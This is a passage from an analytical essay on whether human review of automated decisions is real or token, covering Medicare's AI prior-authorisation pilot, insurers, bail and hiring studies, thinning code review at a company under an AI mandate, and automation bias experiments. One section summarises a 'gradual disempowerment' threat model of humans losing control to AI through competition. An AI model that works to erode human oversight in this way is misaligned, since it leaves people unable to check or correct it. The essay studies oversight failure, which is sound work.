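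Part of that decline may involve cases that no clinician ever reviewed. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma rancher, used to drive two and a half hours each way for an injection in his back. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that the new process required an additional trip, and that when his clinic asked him to make another, he did not go. The promise of human review covers refusals, so it does not protect patients who give up or whose doctors stop asking.

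Most of what outsiders know about the companies' conduct came out through a lawsuit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS and obtained about 1,800 pages of records. According to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, the records show that within three months CMS had asked at least four of the six companies for information or for plans to correct problems. EFF describes late answers, technical failures and poor communication with doctors. The requests are evidence that CMS supervises the companies, but they mostly concerned speed and service, and EFF's description doesn't mention how thoroughly clinicians reviewed cases.

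HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* quotes Cohere Health, the company in Texas, as saying that its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals". It also cites an estimate by federal and company officials that about 62 percent of requests in Texas succeeded at the first attempt. Cohere's statement may be accurate. If the software approves the clear cases and sends the rest to clinicians, it denies nobody, but the clinicians know that it did not approve any of the requests they review.

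Knowing the number of refusals and the hours clinicians spent on them would go a long way towards testing the promise. Suppose a company received 10,000 requests a month and approved 62 percent at once. At 15 minutes each, the other 3,800 would need 950 hours, or about seven full-time clinicians. A company with only one clinician could give each file about two minutes. A third figure, the clinicians' override rate, would show whether they ever disagree with the software. CMS does not appear to have published any of the three, and according to the newsletter, the agency has declined congressional requests to release the companies' contracts and applications.

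None of this shows that WISeR's clinicians are approving refusals without properly reviewing them. They may be careful, and CMS may have the figures to prove it. But patients have to trust that the clinicians' review, the central safeguard, works, on the word of an agency that saves money on each refusal and companies that earn money from it.

### Can the promise bind the institution?

Defenders of such promises can reply that making them in public gives others a way to hold the institution to its word. The lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth support this argument, since both rely at least partly on written promises that a person would decide. Without those promises, the patients would have had a weaker case. Similarly, CMS had presented WISeR's clinicians as a safeguard, which allowed EFF to question whether they are enough of one.

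CMS can also enforce the promise directly, by withholding payment from a company whose clinicians do not do the work or by removing the company from the programme. This gives CMS more power over these companies than the public has over most institutions that advertise a human reviewer.

How much a promise of human review constrains a company depends on its wording and on who can enforce it. CMS specifies who must review a refusal and against which criteria, which is more precise than promising "a human in the loop". It does not specify how long the clinician should take or what evidence she must read, or bar the company from judging her by the number of refusals she upholds. A patient can appeal and get the treatment paid for without learning whether anyone read the first request.

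Institutions also have a reason to keep their promises vague. A precise promise is easier to enforce and, if the experiments are right, wins hardly any more acceptance than a vague one. Cigna's patients could sue because their plans specified what a medical director would determine. A customer whose insurer has promised only that "humans remain involved" would find it hard to show what the insurer had failed to do.

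## The case that little review is the right amount

Defenders of thin review dispute the assumption, shared by the explanations so far, that it harms the customer, the patient or the defendant. If the insurer's software is right more often than its staff, they argue, a reviewer who spends twenty minutes on a file will catch some real mistakes but will also reverse some correct decisions. If people overrule a good system mostly when it is right, careful review makes outcomes worse and wastes money. It would then be sensible for an insurer to spend six seconds on each file, even if it had to pay for every error.

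The argument predates AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies comparing experts' forecasts with those of simple formulas, on questions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies in 2000 and found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average, and that experts did substantially better in only a small minority.

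Most of these studies compare a person's judgment with a formula's. But a reviewer sees the software's answer and can keep it, so in principle she could do better than either alone by changing it only when she knows something the software does not. Defenders of little review claim that she usually changes it in the wrong cases.

### The cost of wrong overrides

The earlier invented example of 100,000 decisions a month, 5 percent of them wrong, left out the correct decisions that reviewers overturn by mistake. Suppose careful reviewers still catch 60 percent of the errors but also wrongly overturn 3 percent of the 95,000 correct decisions, while token reviewers are too rushed to overturn any.

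| | No review | Token review | Careful review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly cost of reviewers | $0 | $10,000 | $600,000 |
| Software's errors caught | 0 | 250 | 3,000 |
| Correct decisions wrongly overturned | 0 | 0 | 2,850 |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 5,000 | 4,750 | 4,850 |

Careful review costs $590,000 more than token review and leaves 100 more people with a wrong decision. The manager would see an override rate of nearly 6 percent, which looks like diligence, but almost half of the overrides are mistakes.

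At $2,000 of harm per error, the additional $590,000 equals the harm from 295 errors. Careful reviewers catch 2,750 more errors than token reviewers, so careful review is worth its cost only if they make fewer than 2,455 wrong overrides, about 2.6 percent of the 95,000 correct decisions. This calculation counts all the harm, whoever bears it. In the earlier notation, careful review is worth its cost if *f*, the share of correct decisions that reviewers overturn, is below (*e*(*h*₁ − *h*₂) − (*c*₁ − *c*₂)/*L*) / (1 − *e*).

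Better software makes the limit much stricter. The limit falls to about 0.26 percent if 1 percent of the software's decisions are wrong, because reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to spoil. If half of the decisions are wrong, it rises to about 54 percent, and almost any conscientious reviewer is worth paying.

The 2.6 percent limit also holds only if both kinds of mistake do equal harm. In the claims office, a wrong override makes the insurer pay $2,000 it did not owe, while a wrong refusal may leave a family with a leaking roof. If a wrong payment does half as much harm as a wrong refusal, the limit doubles to about 5.2 percent. Someone has to judge how the two harms compare, and the insurer has a financial interest in that judgment.

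### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Few institutions know how often their reviewers overturn a sound decision. Researchers have come closest to measuring this in cases where later events show whether a decision was sound.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that hired people for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. Hiring managers saw the rating but could hire whom they liked. Half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training, so the companies badly wanted people who would stay. Introducing the test increased new workers' tenure by about a quarter.

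The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant went unhired. They compared managers at the same location who had similar applicants. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed 6 to 7 percent less time. The test lengthened stays by about 26 percent at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9 percent at locations where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

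At the six companies that recorded output per hour, it was no higher for managers who made more exceptions, which suggests they were not accepting shorter stays in return for faster workers. Companies sometimes hired passed-over applicants in a later month, so the researchers could see how long they stayed. Green and yellow applicants who had been passed over for a red one stayed 12 to 14 percent longer than the red applicant did. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4 percent longer, a difference that could be due to chance.

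The data do not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where green applicants turned the job down. The researchers also compared managers who already behaved differently, rather than assigning managers more or less discretion. They caution that a manager's judgment may be worth more in skilled jobs. The managers in the study generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

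### Judges who overruled a risk score

A fairer test would show what would have happened if the reviewer had followed the system. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated this for 62 bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States. Between October 2016 and March 2020, the judges decided 37,855 cases in which they had a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain, or 18 percent overall.

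Nobody learns whether detaining a defendant was a mistake, because a detained defendant cannot miss a court date or commit a crime on the street. A strict judge will also see less misconduct than a lenient one, even if she is no better at judging risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the city had released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. Some of those people had stayed in jail. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate how the jailed defendants would have behaved from the records of judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores.

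Misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, was 2.4 percentage points (15 percent) higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The less skilled judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became more likely to detain other defendants who posed little risk. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, none of which the algorithm considered.

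This is the best field evidence for the defenders' view, but it doesn't quite test careful review. The judges had full authority to override the algorithm but very little information. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. The study measures the results of overriding a fairly good system under these conditions, so it can't show whether longer hearings would have led to better overrides or only to more confident ones. The better judges seem to have gained their advantage from facts the algorithm didn't use, which is a reason to think better information would help.

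A court that wanted to let only skilled judges override would struggle to identify them reliably, because the estimates were too imprecise even with about 600 cases per judge. Getting all judges to defer more may not work either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, but misconduct barely changed.

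### What experiments with AI add

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, an AI system and the two together on the same task. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, though 0.64 better than people alone.

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one set of experiments that all used the same design, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73 percent accuracy, people with 55 percent, and the two together with 69 percent. At identifying birds, the AI also scored 73 percent, but people scored 81 and the combination 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people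 who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

These experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so the AI systems in them are long out of date. If newer systems beat people at more tasks, adding a human reviewer will do harm in more cases, which helps the defenders' case.

A newer reading of the same experiments gives this argument less support. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that only 10 of the 74 papers behind the analysis included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Without this feedback, people and AI together tended to do worse than the better of the two alone (−0.17), and with it they tended to do slightly better (+0.12), although neither figure differs clearly from zero. Explaining the AI's advice was associated with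 a clear loss when participants had no feedback (−0.31) and a possible gain when they had it (+0.30). No experiment compared feedback with no feedback directly, so other differences between the studies may account for the pattern.

A claims reviewer rarely learns what happened to a file, and those are the conditions in which people and automated systems did worst together. A defender of little review can fairly say that her review adds little, but the insurer chose not to tell her how her decisions turned out.

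Expertise alone does not solve the problem. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first version 2023) reports an experiment that gave professional radiologists AI predictions, background information about the patient, or both. The background information improved their performance, but on average the predictions did not. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same scan. The paper concludes that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, a hospital should give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI advice.

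*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) sometimes comes up in this debate, but it concerns the opposite mistake. In the experiment, 1,339 Greek teachers were asked to check a mark of 5 out of 10 that was always wrong. The correct mark was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others, and a list showed which of the student's answers were right. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark and others that an algorithm had.

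When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks ended up further from the correct one if they believed an algorithm had given the harsh mark. This distance, which the researchers call the "grading fairness gap", measures error, not differences between groups of students. It was 22 percent larger for the algorithm after statistical adjustments and about 14 percent larger in the raw averages (1.6 points against 1.4). When the mark was too generous, its source made no clear difference.

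The proposed mark was always wrong, so the experiment cannot show whether teachers would replace correct marks with wrong ones. It does show that teachers left about half of a three-point error in place even with the answer in front of them. For the calculation above, this is evidence that careful reviewers catch fewer errors than one might hope, which also weakens the case for paying them.

This argument assumes that the system is good, and an institution has to establish that for each task. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) reports that Cambridge researchers had three leading AI systems, including the April 2026 versions of Claude and ChatGPT, mark more than 750 undergraduate essays. The AI's degree class matched the human one only about half the time. Human markers disagree with each other too, so some of the mismatches may be the humans'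 mistakes. Still, a university could not cite Meehl to justify a six-second check of those marks.

### Open automation, with audit and appeal

If careful review of every file does more harm than good, the insurer can let the software decide, tell customers so, and keep its reviewers for appeals. In the earlier example of review on request, 2,000 people asked for a review, half of them with good reason, and staff corrected 600 errors for $60,000 a month. If staff also overturn 3 percent of the 1,000 sound decisions, they add 30 errors. That leaves 4,430 wrong decisions, compared with 4,850 after a careful review of everything at ten times the cost. Reviewing appeals does more good because errors are common in those files.

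But four thousand people with wrong decisions never appealed, so the insurer also needs an audit. Checking 1,000 random decisions for half an hour each would cost $30,000 and estimate the error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. The auditors would have to be more accurate than ordinary reviewers, who would report about 58 errors in that sample, nearly half of them false alarms. The insurer might therefore have two experts read each file separately.

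Efficiency is a reason for little review, but not for presenting a six-second click as human review. An insurer that trusts its software could publish the audit results instead. The click adds almost nothing to accuracy, and it may deprive the customer of the right to a real review if the law grants one only when software decides alone.

Some insurers can reply that they are not free to automate openly, since many American states let only doctors refuse coverage on medical grounds. A quick signature is then the cheapest way to use software they believe is better. That is a reason to show the legislature the error rates and ask it to change the rule, but it doesn't entitle insurers to make the change privately, particularly if lawmakers wanted refusals to take a doctor's time.

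The case for little review is also more believable from an institution that has tested it. U.S. Bank stopped its tests after they showed that alerts below its cut-off deserved investigation. A manager may be right that little review is enough, but she has no grounds for saying so if she has never measured how many errors her reviewers catch or how many sound decisions they wrongly change.

### Cases that an average hides

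Meehl himself described the standard exception. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. Meehl and two colleagues later wrote that experts think they see far more such exceptions than there are, and the evidence on the bail judges supports this.

Some exceptions are real, though. Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims a month, and one in 1,000 depends on a fact that the software never receives. If the software gets all of those wrong, its error rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points, and an audit of 1,000 decisions would probably find about one such case. But 100 people a month would receive a wrong decision that any attentive reader could have corrected. An appeal can help them if they know to make one. The Greek teachers raised similar cases when Goulas and colleagues invited comments, such as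 a pupil who had been ill or a girl whose family would marry her off if she had to repeat a year.

For decisions like these, the 2.6 percent limit has no clear meaning, because people may reasonably disagree about which overrides were wrong. Researchers have measured overrides where there is a definite outcome to count. Hoffman and colleagues used the length of time a worker stayed. Angelova and colleagues chose bail partly because the law gives bail judges a single aim. They note that sentencing judges may pursue several aims at once, which makes the effect of their discretion much harder to estimate. Both studies' results therefore apply well to duplicate claims and misread dates, but poorly to the customer who filed late because he was in intensive care.

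None of these studies measured whether the people affected felt heard. In the bail study, the judges' overrides made decisions less accurate without giving defendants much of a hearing, since they appeared by video link from the jail before judges who had mostly decided already. Replacing those judges with the algorithm would take little away from the defendants. A city that wanted to hear them would need longer hearings, and it could not justify the expense by accuracy alone.

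## Is symbolic review designed, or does it happen by neglect?

In many offices, perhaps nobody compared the options and chose six seconds a file, though defenders of minimal review write as if somebody had. An insurer that keeps a reviewer only for her signature, or to have someone to blame, has designed a symbolic review. Review can also start out real and become symbolic by neglect, because the number of files grows, the number of reviewers doesn't, and nothing visibly goes wrong.

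### How review thins without a decision

Suppose the claims office starts with ten minutes for each proposed refusal. The number of files grows by 5 percent a month (an invented figure) while the staff stays the same size. The reviewer has 5.6 minutes for each file after one year, 3.1 after two and 1.7 after three, but she never loses more than half a minute per file in a month. Few customers appeal, so the manager hears about few mistakes. A reviewer who joins in the third year learns from her colleagues that two or three minutes per file is normal.

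The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls a process like this the normalization of deviance, in which people in an organization come to accept as normal what outsiders would consider a breach of its standards. She developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Cold had stiffened the O-rings, the rubber seals between sections of the booster rockets. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers had advised against launching below 53°F, and it was 36°F at liftoff.

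Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recalls that she chose the Challenger accident as an example of misconduct and had to abandon that explanation in the thirteenth month. A presidential commission had described managers who broke rules to keep to a schedule. When Vaughan studied the three most controversial violations, she found that NASA's own procedures allowed what the managers had done. She then traced the decisions about the boosters back to 1977. When hot gas damaged the O-rings on earlier flights, engineers examined the damage, tried to correct it and formally accepted the remaining risk, and the shuttle returned safely. Each decision started from the level of damage accepted the time before, so the standard moved a long way in small steps.

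A claims office could drift more easily than NASA did, because it seldom learns what happens after it refuses a claim, whereas NASA's engineers inspected the seals after each flight.

Scott Snook's book *Friendly Fire* (2000) describes a related process, which he calls practical drift. In 1994, American fighter jets shot down two American army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The helicopter crews, the fighter pilots and the controllers had each adapted the written procedures to suit their own work and assumed everyone else still followed them. Practice had moved away from the rules, whereas in Vaughan's case people kept to a standard that had itself moved. An auditor comparing a review desk's conduct with its manual would therefore find practical drift but could miss normalized deviance.

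Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who keep approving an AI agent's requests stop paying close attention and gradually lose the skills they need to catch its errors. If so, review could weaken even if an office kept review time constant. Their position paper draws on other people's studies and does not measure how quickly this happens.

### Competition as a cause

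Managers may also cut review that they would rather keep. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, without any AI system seizing power. One mechanism is competition. Companies that keep strict human oversight would probably fall behind those that hand control to AI, because the software is faster and cheaper to expand. Oversight boards might still meet, and politicians might still sign laws, while software largely determined the outcomes.

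In the earlier example of 100,000 decisions a month, careful review cost $5.90 more per decision than token review. A careful insurer has to recover that sum from its customers, who compare prices but cannot see how carefully claims are reviewed. It must then copy its cheaper rival or lose business. Managers who switch to token review know what they are cutting, so this is not neglect in Vaughan's sense, although none of them wanted the result.

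*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That matters for the larger prediction that humanity will lose control, but less for a review desk, where existing software is already cheap enough to create the pressure. A better objection is that careful review is a competitive disadvantage only if customers cannot see it or do not bear the consequences of errors. Competition also cannot easily explain thin review at the Home Office, which has no rivals. Kulveit and colleagues suggest, however, that ministries face other pressures to automate, including the promise of cheaper administration.

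### A company that doubled its output

The best measurements of review under growing volume come from software development. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which a colleague traditionally checks before the company merges them into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

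The company reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. By then, the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
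| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests that the company merged | 91% | 85% |

Reviewers kept up their effort, but the number of pull requests grew faster. For every 100 pull requests before the mandate, there were about 310 in April 2026. On that scale, the number that received a written comment rose from about 39 to about 65, while the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

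The company's usual signs of quality barely changed. The merge rate fell by six points, which He and colleagues treat as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

These results show how easily review can thin without triggering an alarm. The mandate's metric, merged pull requests, captured the extra output but not the loss of human scrutiny. The results do not show that the lost review was worthless, because a flat merge rate is weak evidence of quality when the check before merging has itself become more lenient. Merge and revert rates also miss defects, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain, as He and colleagues point out. The figures do not show that the remaining review was symbolic either, since a reviewer may read carefully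 and approve without comment. AI-authored changes took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to a merge than other changes by the same developer in the same month.

The case does not support pure neglect either. Rising volume overwhelmed the reviewers without anyone deciding that it should, but late in the period the company decided to start sending changes through AI review and automatic approval.

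Open-source projects show a similar pattern, even though volunteers often do the work and no manager sets a target. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79 percent of merged pull requests written by a person with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Changes from contributors with little ownership of the code passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, and it is hard to see why anyone would plan that. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61 percent of pull requests by AI agents in popular projects had no recorded review, although maintainers may have looked without leaving a trace. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that human review across 224 organizations generally declined as signs of AI use increased. It also reports a gap in review of 8.1 percentage points between AI and other changes,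 but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

Such projects rarely have a regulator to satisfy or a customer to reassure, so neither can explain why review is thin. But they also seldom promise that a person will check every change, so their review is more often missing than symbolic.

### How often do managers calculate?

Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, criticizes the common picture of managers as "amoral calculators" who break rules after weighing the gain against the likely penalty. She cites Peter Grabosky's study of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, which found evidence in only two that costs and benefits had been carefully weighed. She also quotes the sociologist Harold Wilensky, who complained of critics who see "diabolical plots where there is only drift".

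Seventeen public bodies are a small sample and may be a poor guide to insurers and banks. Vaughan herself mentions executives of electrical equipment companies who fixed prices knowing it was illegal. She argues that researchers have to establish which explanation fits a case, because they cannot tell from the outcome alone.

### Four tests

An outsider can look for four kinds of evidence that a symbolic review was designed.

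The most useful evidence is what the institution did after learning that its review was failing. Neglect depends on nobody noticing, so managers who are clearly shown the failure and change nothing have made a choice. But this inference requires caution, because NASA's managers heard the engineers' warning before the Challenger launch and sincerely believed the risk was acceptable.

Concealment helps show whether symbolic review was designed. People who think a practice is normal have little reason to hide it, so someone who deletes it from a presentation expects objections. But managers may start hiding a practice years after it began innocently.

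High caseloads also don't easily explain why overriding a decision takes more work than confirming it. A growing backlog leaves reviewers less time for both, but if only overriding requires filling in a text box, somebody had to design it that way. That person may only have wanted to collect feedback for the engineers, so the box shows more clearly that someone made a choice than why they made it.

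Finally, an institution may review carefully where its own money is at stake. If the insurer gives staff half an hour to check a large payment but six seconds to check a large refusal, it evidently knows how to pay for review. The difference is harder to explain by neglect, which should shorten both checks.

The table applies these tests to the cases so far.

| Case | Response to evidence of failure | Hid the facts? | Extra friction only on disagreement? | Better review where errors cost it money? |
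|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Bancorp | Stopped the tests | Yes, from its regulator | Unknown | Unknown |
| TD Bank | Kept the budget flat and nearly stopped testing | Partly: gave its regulator a misleading picture of Zelle monitoring | Unknown | Unknown |
| naviHealth | Disputed | Unknown | Yes, in effect: longer stays used up the 1 percent allowance | Unknown |
| Home Office | Unknown | Unknown | Yes: only a rejection needs reasons | Unknown |
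| Cigna | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No sign: software paid matching claims without a reviewer |
| Software company | Moved more work to AI review and automatic approval | No sign: gave researchers its data | Unknown | No: review of its own product thinned |

The strongest evidence of design comes from U.S. Bancorp, but its managers did not start with a plan to make review fail. They lowered the cap on alerts over several years. This may have begun as drift, but it was deliberate by the time they stopped the tests.

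The tests are better at detecting bad faith than at detecting design, as the Cigna case shows. Cigna's managers clearly designed a fast review, since they built the software and sent the idea to their lawyers, yet the table has almost no evidence against them. A manager who sincerely believes that one click is enough has nothing to hide and may never see evidence of failure. Someone also chose naviHealth's target, whether or not that person expected it to discourage sound extensions of care.

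The table probably makes design look more common than it is. Prosecutors obtain memos, and plaintiffs sue over practices that look deliberate. A review desk that nobody has thought about for five years produces neither memos nor lawsuits. The many unknowns in the last column also matter. Comparing two review desks inside one institution would require only staffing figures, but outsiders almost never get them.

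### Why intent matters to a court

Some laws punish deliberate failure much more harshly than carelessness. American law on money-laundering controls originally limited the fine for a single negligent violation to $500, while a wilful one can bring a fine many times larger. The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that regulators may fine a company under the GDPR only for an intentional or negligent breach, and they must consider which it was when they set the amount. Intent matters less in a contract case, so patients suing UnitedHealth for breaking a written promise don't have to prove that it did so deliberately.

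Punishing knowledge more than ignorance can discourage managers from testing their reviewers. A manager who never tests them can say she did not know they were missing errors, while one who tests them and cannot afford to act creates evidence against herself. FinCEN reduces the advantage of not testing by treating reckless disregard and deliberate blindness as wilful, but an office that never thought of testing may still fare better than one that tested and stopped.

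The cause also affects which remedy is likely to work. Telling managers that their review is failing may be enough if they had not noticed, but useless if they intended it. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside targets for output, and decide in advance which changes may skip human review. Those steps suit an organization where review weakened through neglect, but a manager who wants a powerless reviewer would meet the coverage target by having the reviewer click through approvals.

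Vaughan doubts that punishment does much to prevent drift, because people who think they are following the rules do not weigh the penalty for breaking them. She is right about the moment of decision, but a fine for failing to check can still give managers a reason to look for drift before then. Exposing drift may not, on its own, prevent it for long. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and Columbia Magazine notes that the investigators' findings echoed those on Challenger.

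Whether a manager ordered six-second reviews or a backlog led to them makes little difference to the customer with the leaking roof. If those reviews leave 4,750 wrong decisions in place each month, they do so either way. The customer may feel more insulted if he learns that somebody planned it, and in some American states he could win additional damages by proving that the insurer acted in bad faith. But he would first have to find out how long anyone spent on his file.

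## Would better-rewarded reviewers catch the errors?

A manager who planned six-second reviews and one who drifted into them can both offer the excuse that reviewers would have missed most of the errors anyway. Green's claim that people cannot provide the oversight that policies require supports this. If he is right, an insurer that gave its employee more time, a fairer scorecard and protection from her manager would get slower approvals and few extra corrections. Institutional incentives would then be only a secondary cause of symbolic review.

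The dispute is about *h*, the share of the software's errors that reviewers override. When people have more reason to look for errors, *h* should rise if incentives keep it low, but barely change if human psychology sets a low limit. Experiments can test this by changing one condition at a time.

### Errors that come with an automated aid

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who studied airline pilots in the 1990s, described automation bias as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it. The employee in the claims office makes a commission error if she confirms a refusal even though the photographs show storm damage.

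Skitka measured both kinds in *Automation*, a report for NASA. She had 80 students do a simulated flying task in which they kept a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed a button at points on a map. Half had an automated aid that told them when to act. The aid failed to mention 6 of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another 6. Skitka told the students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

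Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 events it failed to mention, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its 6 wrong instructions, and only one of them followed none. They still did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for students without it, because the aid was usually right.

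On average, the participants underrated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81 percent of events when it caught 94 percent. They still followed it into errors that a glance at the gauges would have prevented, so many of them probably erred because they didn't look. But they were taking part to satisfy a course requirement and had little to gain by looking.

### Having to answer for the result

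In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability would help. Students did a similar flying task, and the researchers held some of them accountable for some aspect of their work. Those accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both kinds. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as speed, did not bring the same benefit.

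A review office that ranks its staff by files closed already holds them accountable, but for speed. Telling reviewers that they are "responsible for the final decision" would not help much if nobody ever asks them about a refusal they confirmed.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result from a simulated combat task in which 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers held accountable.

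The results for professionals were less encouraging. Mosier and her co-authors also tried to make their pilots feel accountable, but this did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of this attempt, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, had reported the same pattern for students and commercial pilots, some of whom may also have been in the later study.

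One explanation is that airline pilots already answer for everything they do, so a researcher asking them to account for their decisions adds almost nothing. Accountability could make much more difference to a claims handler whose approvals nobody reads. But the pilots' sense of accountability is weak evidence that accountability works, because it wasn't randomly assigned, and careful pilots may both feel more responsible and check more.

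Accountability can also make decisions worse. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, note that people who must justify themselves often work harder, but may decide less well when they try to anticipate what the person they answer to wants to hear. The students in the flying task answered to researchers who wanted accuracy, but if the claims manager likes agreement, making the reviewer answer to her would produce more agreement.

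### Effort, money and time

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* treats inattention as a sensible response to good software. In his model, people have less reason to make an effort as the AI improves, so a person working with a better AI can get worse results than one working with a poorer AI. To test this, he hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave a random subset of the recruiters recommendations from an algorithm. Collins (2024) explains in *Human-AI collaboration* that the recruiters judged applicants' mathematical ability, which had been measured by an international test of adult skills.

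Recruiters with the better AI did worse than those with the poorer one. They spent less time and effort on each résumé and did not improve over time, according to Big Think, while recruiters with the poorer AI stayed alert and got better at working with it. Dell'Acqua assigned the AI at random, so the difference came from how hard the recruiters tried and not from their skill. He varied the quality of the AI but not the recruiters' pay, so his experiment supports the incentive explanation only indirectly.

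Better software raises the reward needed to get reviewers to read carefully. Suppose that reading a file carefully takes effort that the claims employee values at 60 cents (an invented figure), and that she would catch 60 percent of the errors if she did. If 5 percent of the proposals are wrong, she finds an error in 3 of every 100 files, so she needs a reward of more than $20 per error caught to make careful reading worthwhile. If the software improves and only 1 percent of proposals are wrong, she needs more than $100. In general, the reward must exceed *k* / (*eh*), where *k* is the dollar value of her effort per file, *e* is the share of proposals that are wrong, and *h* is the share of errors she catches when she reads carefully.

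The total cost to the insurer hardly changes. With 100,000 files a month, it would pay $60,000 either way, at $20 for each of 3,000 corrections or $100 for each of 600. But at $100 it gets a fifth as many corrections, and it still has to find out which overrides were right before it can pay for them.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) varied the reward directly in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Across five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI that sometimes suggested the wrong one. How often participants accepted wrong suggestions depended on how hard the suggestions were to check and how much money participants could earn by being right. They seem to have weighed the effort of checking against the reward, much as Dell'Acqua's model assumes.

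Similarly, Charvi Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found in *Deciding Fast and Slow* that people stuck less closely to an AI's answer when they had more time to consider a case.

Mazes suit the incentive explanation, though, because anyone can reliably find the right path with enough effort. The reviewer with the roof photographs could study them for an hour without learning whether wear or a storm caused the damage.

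### Doctors with a failing AI

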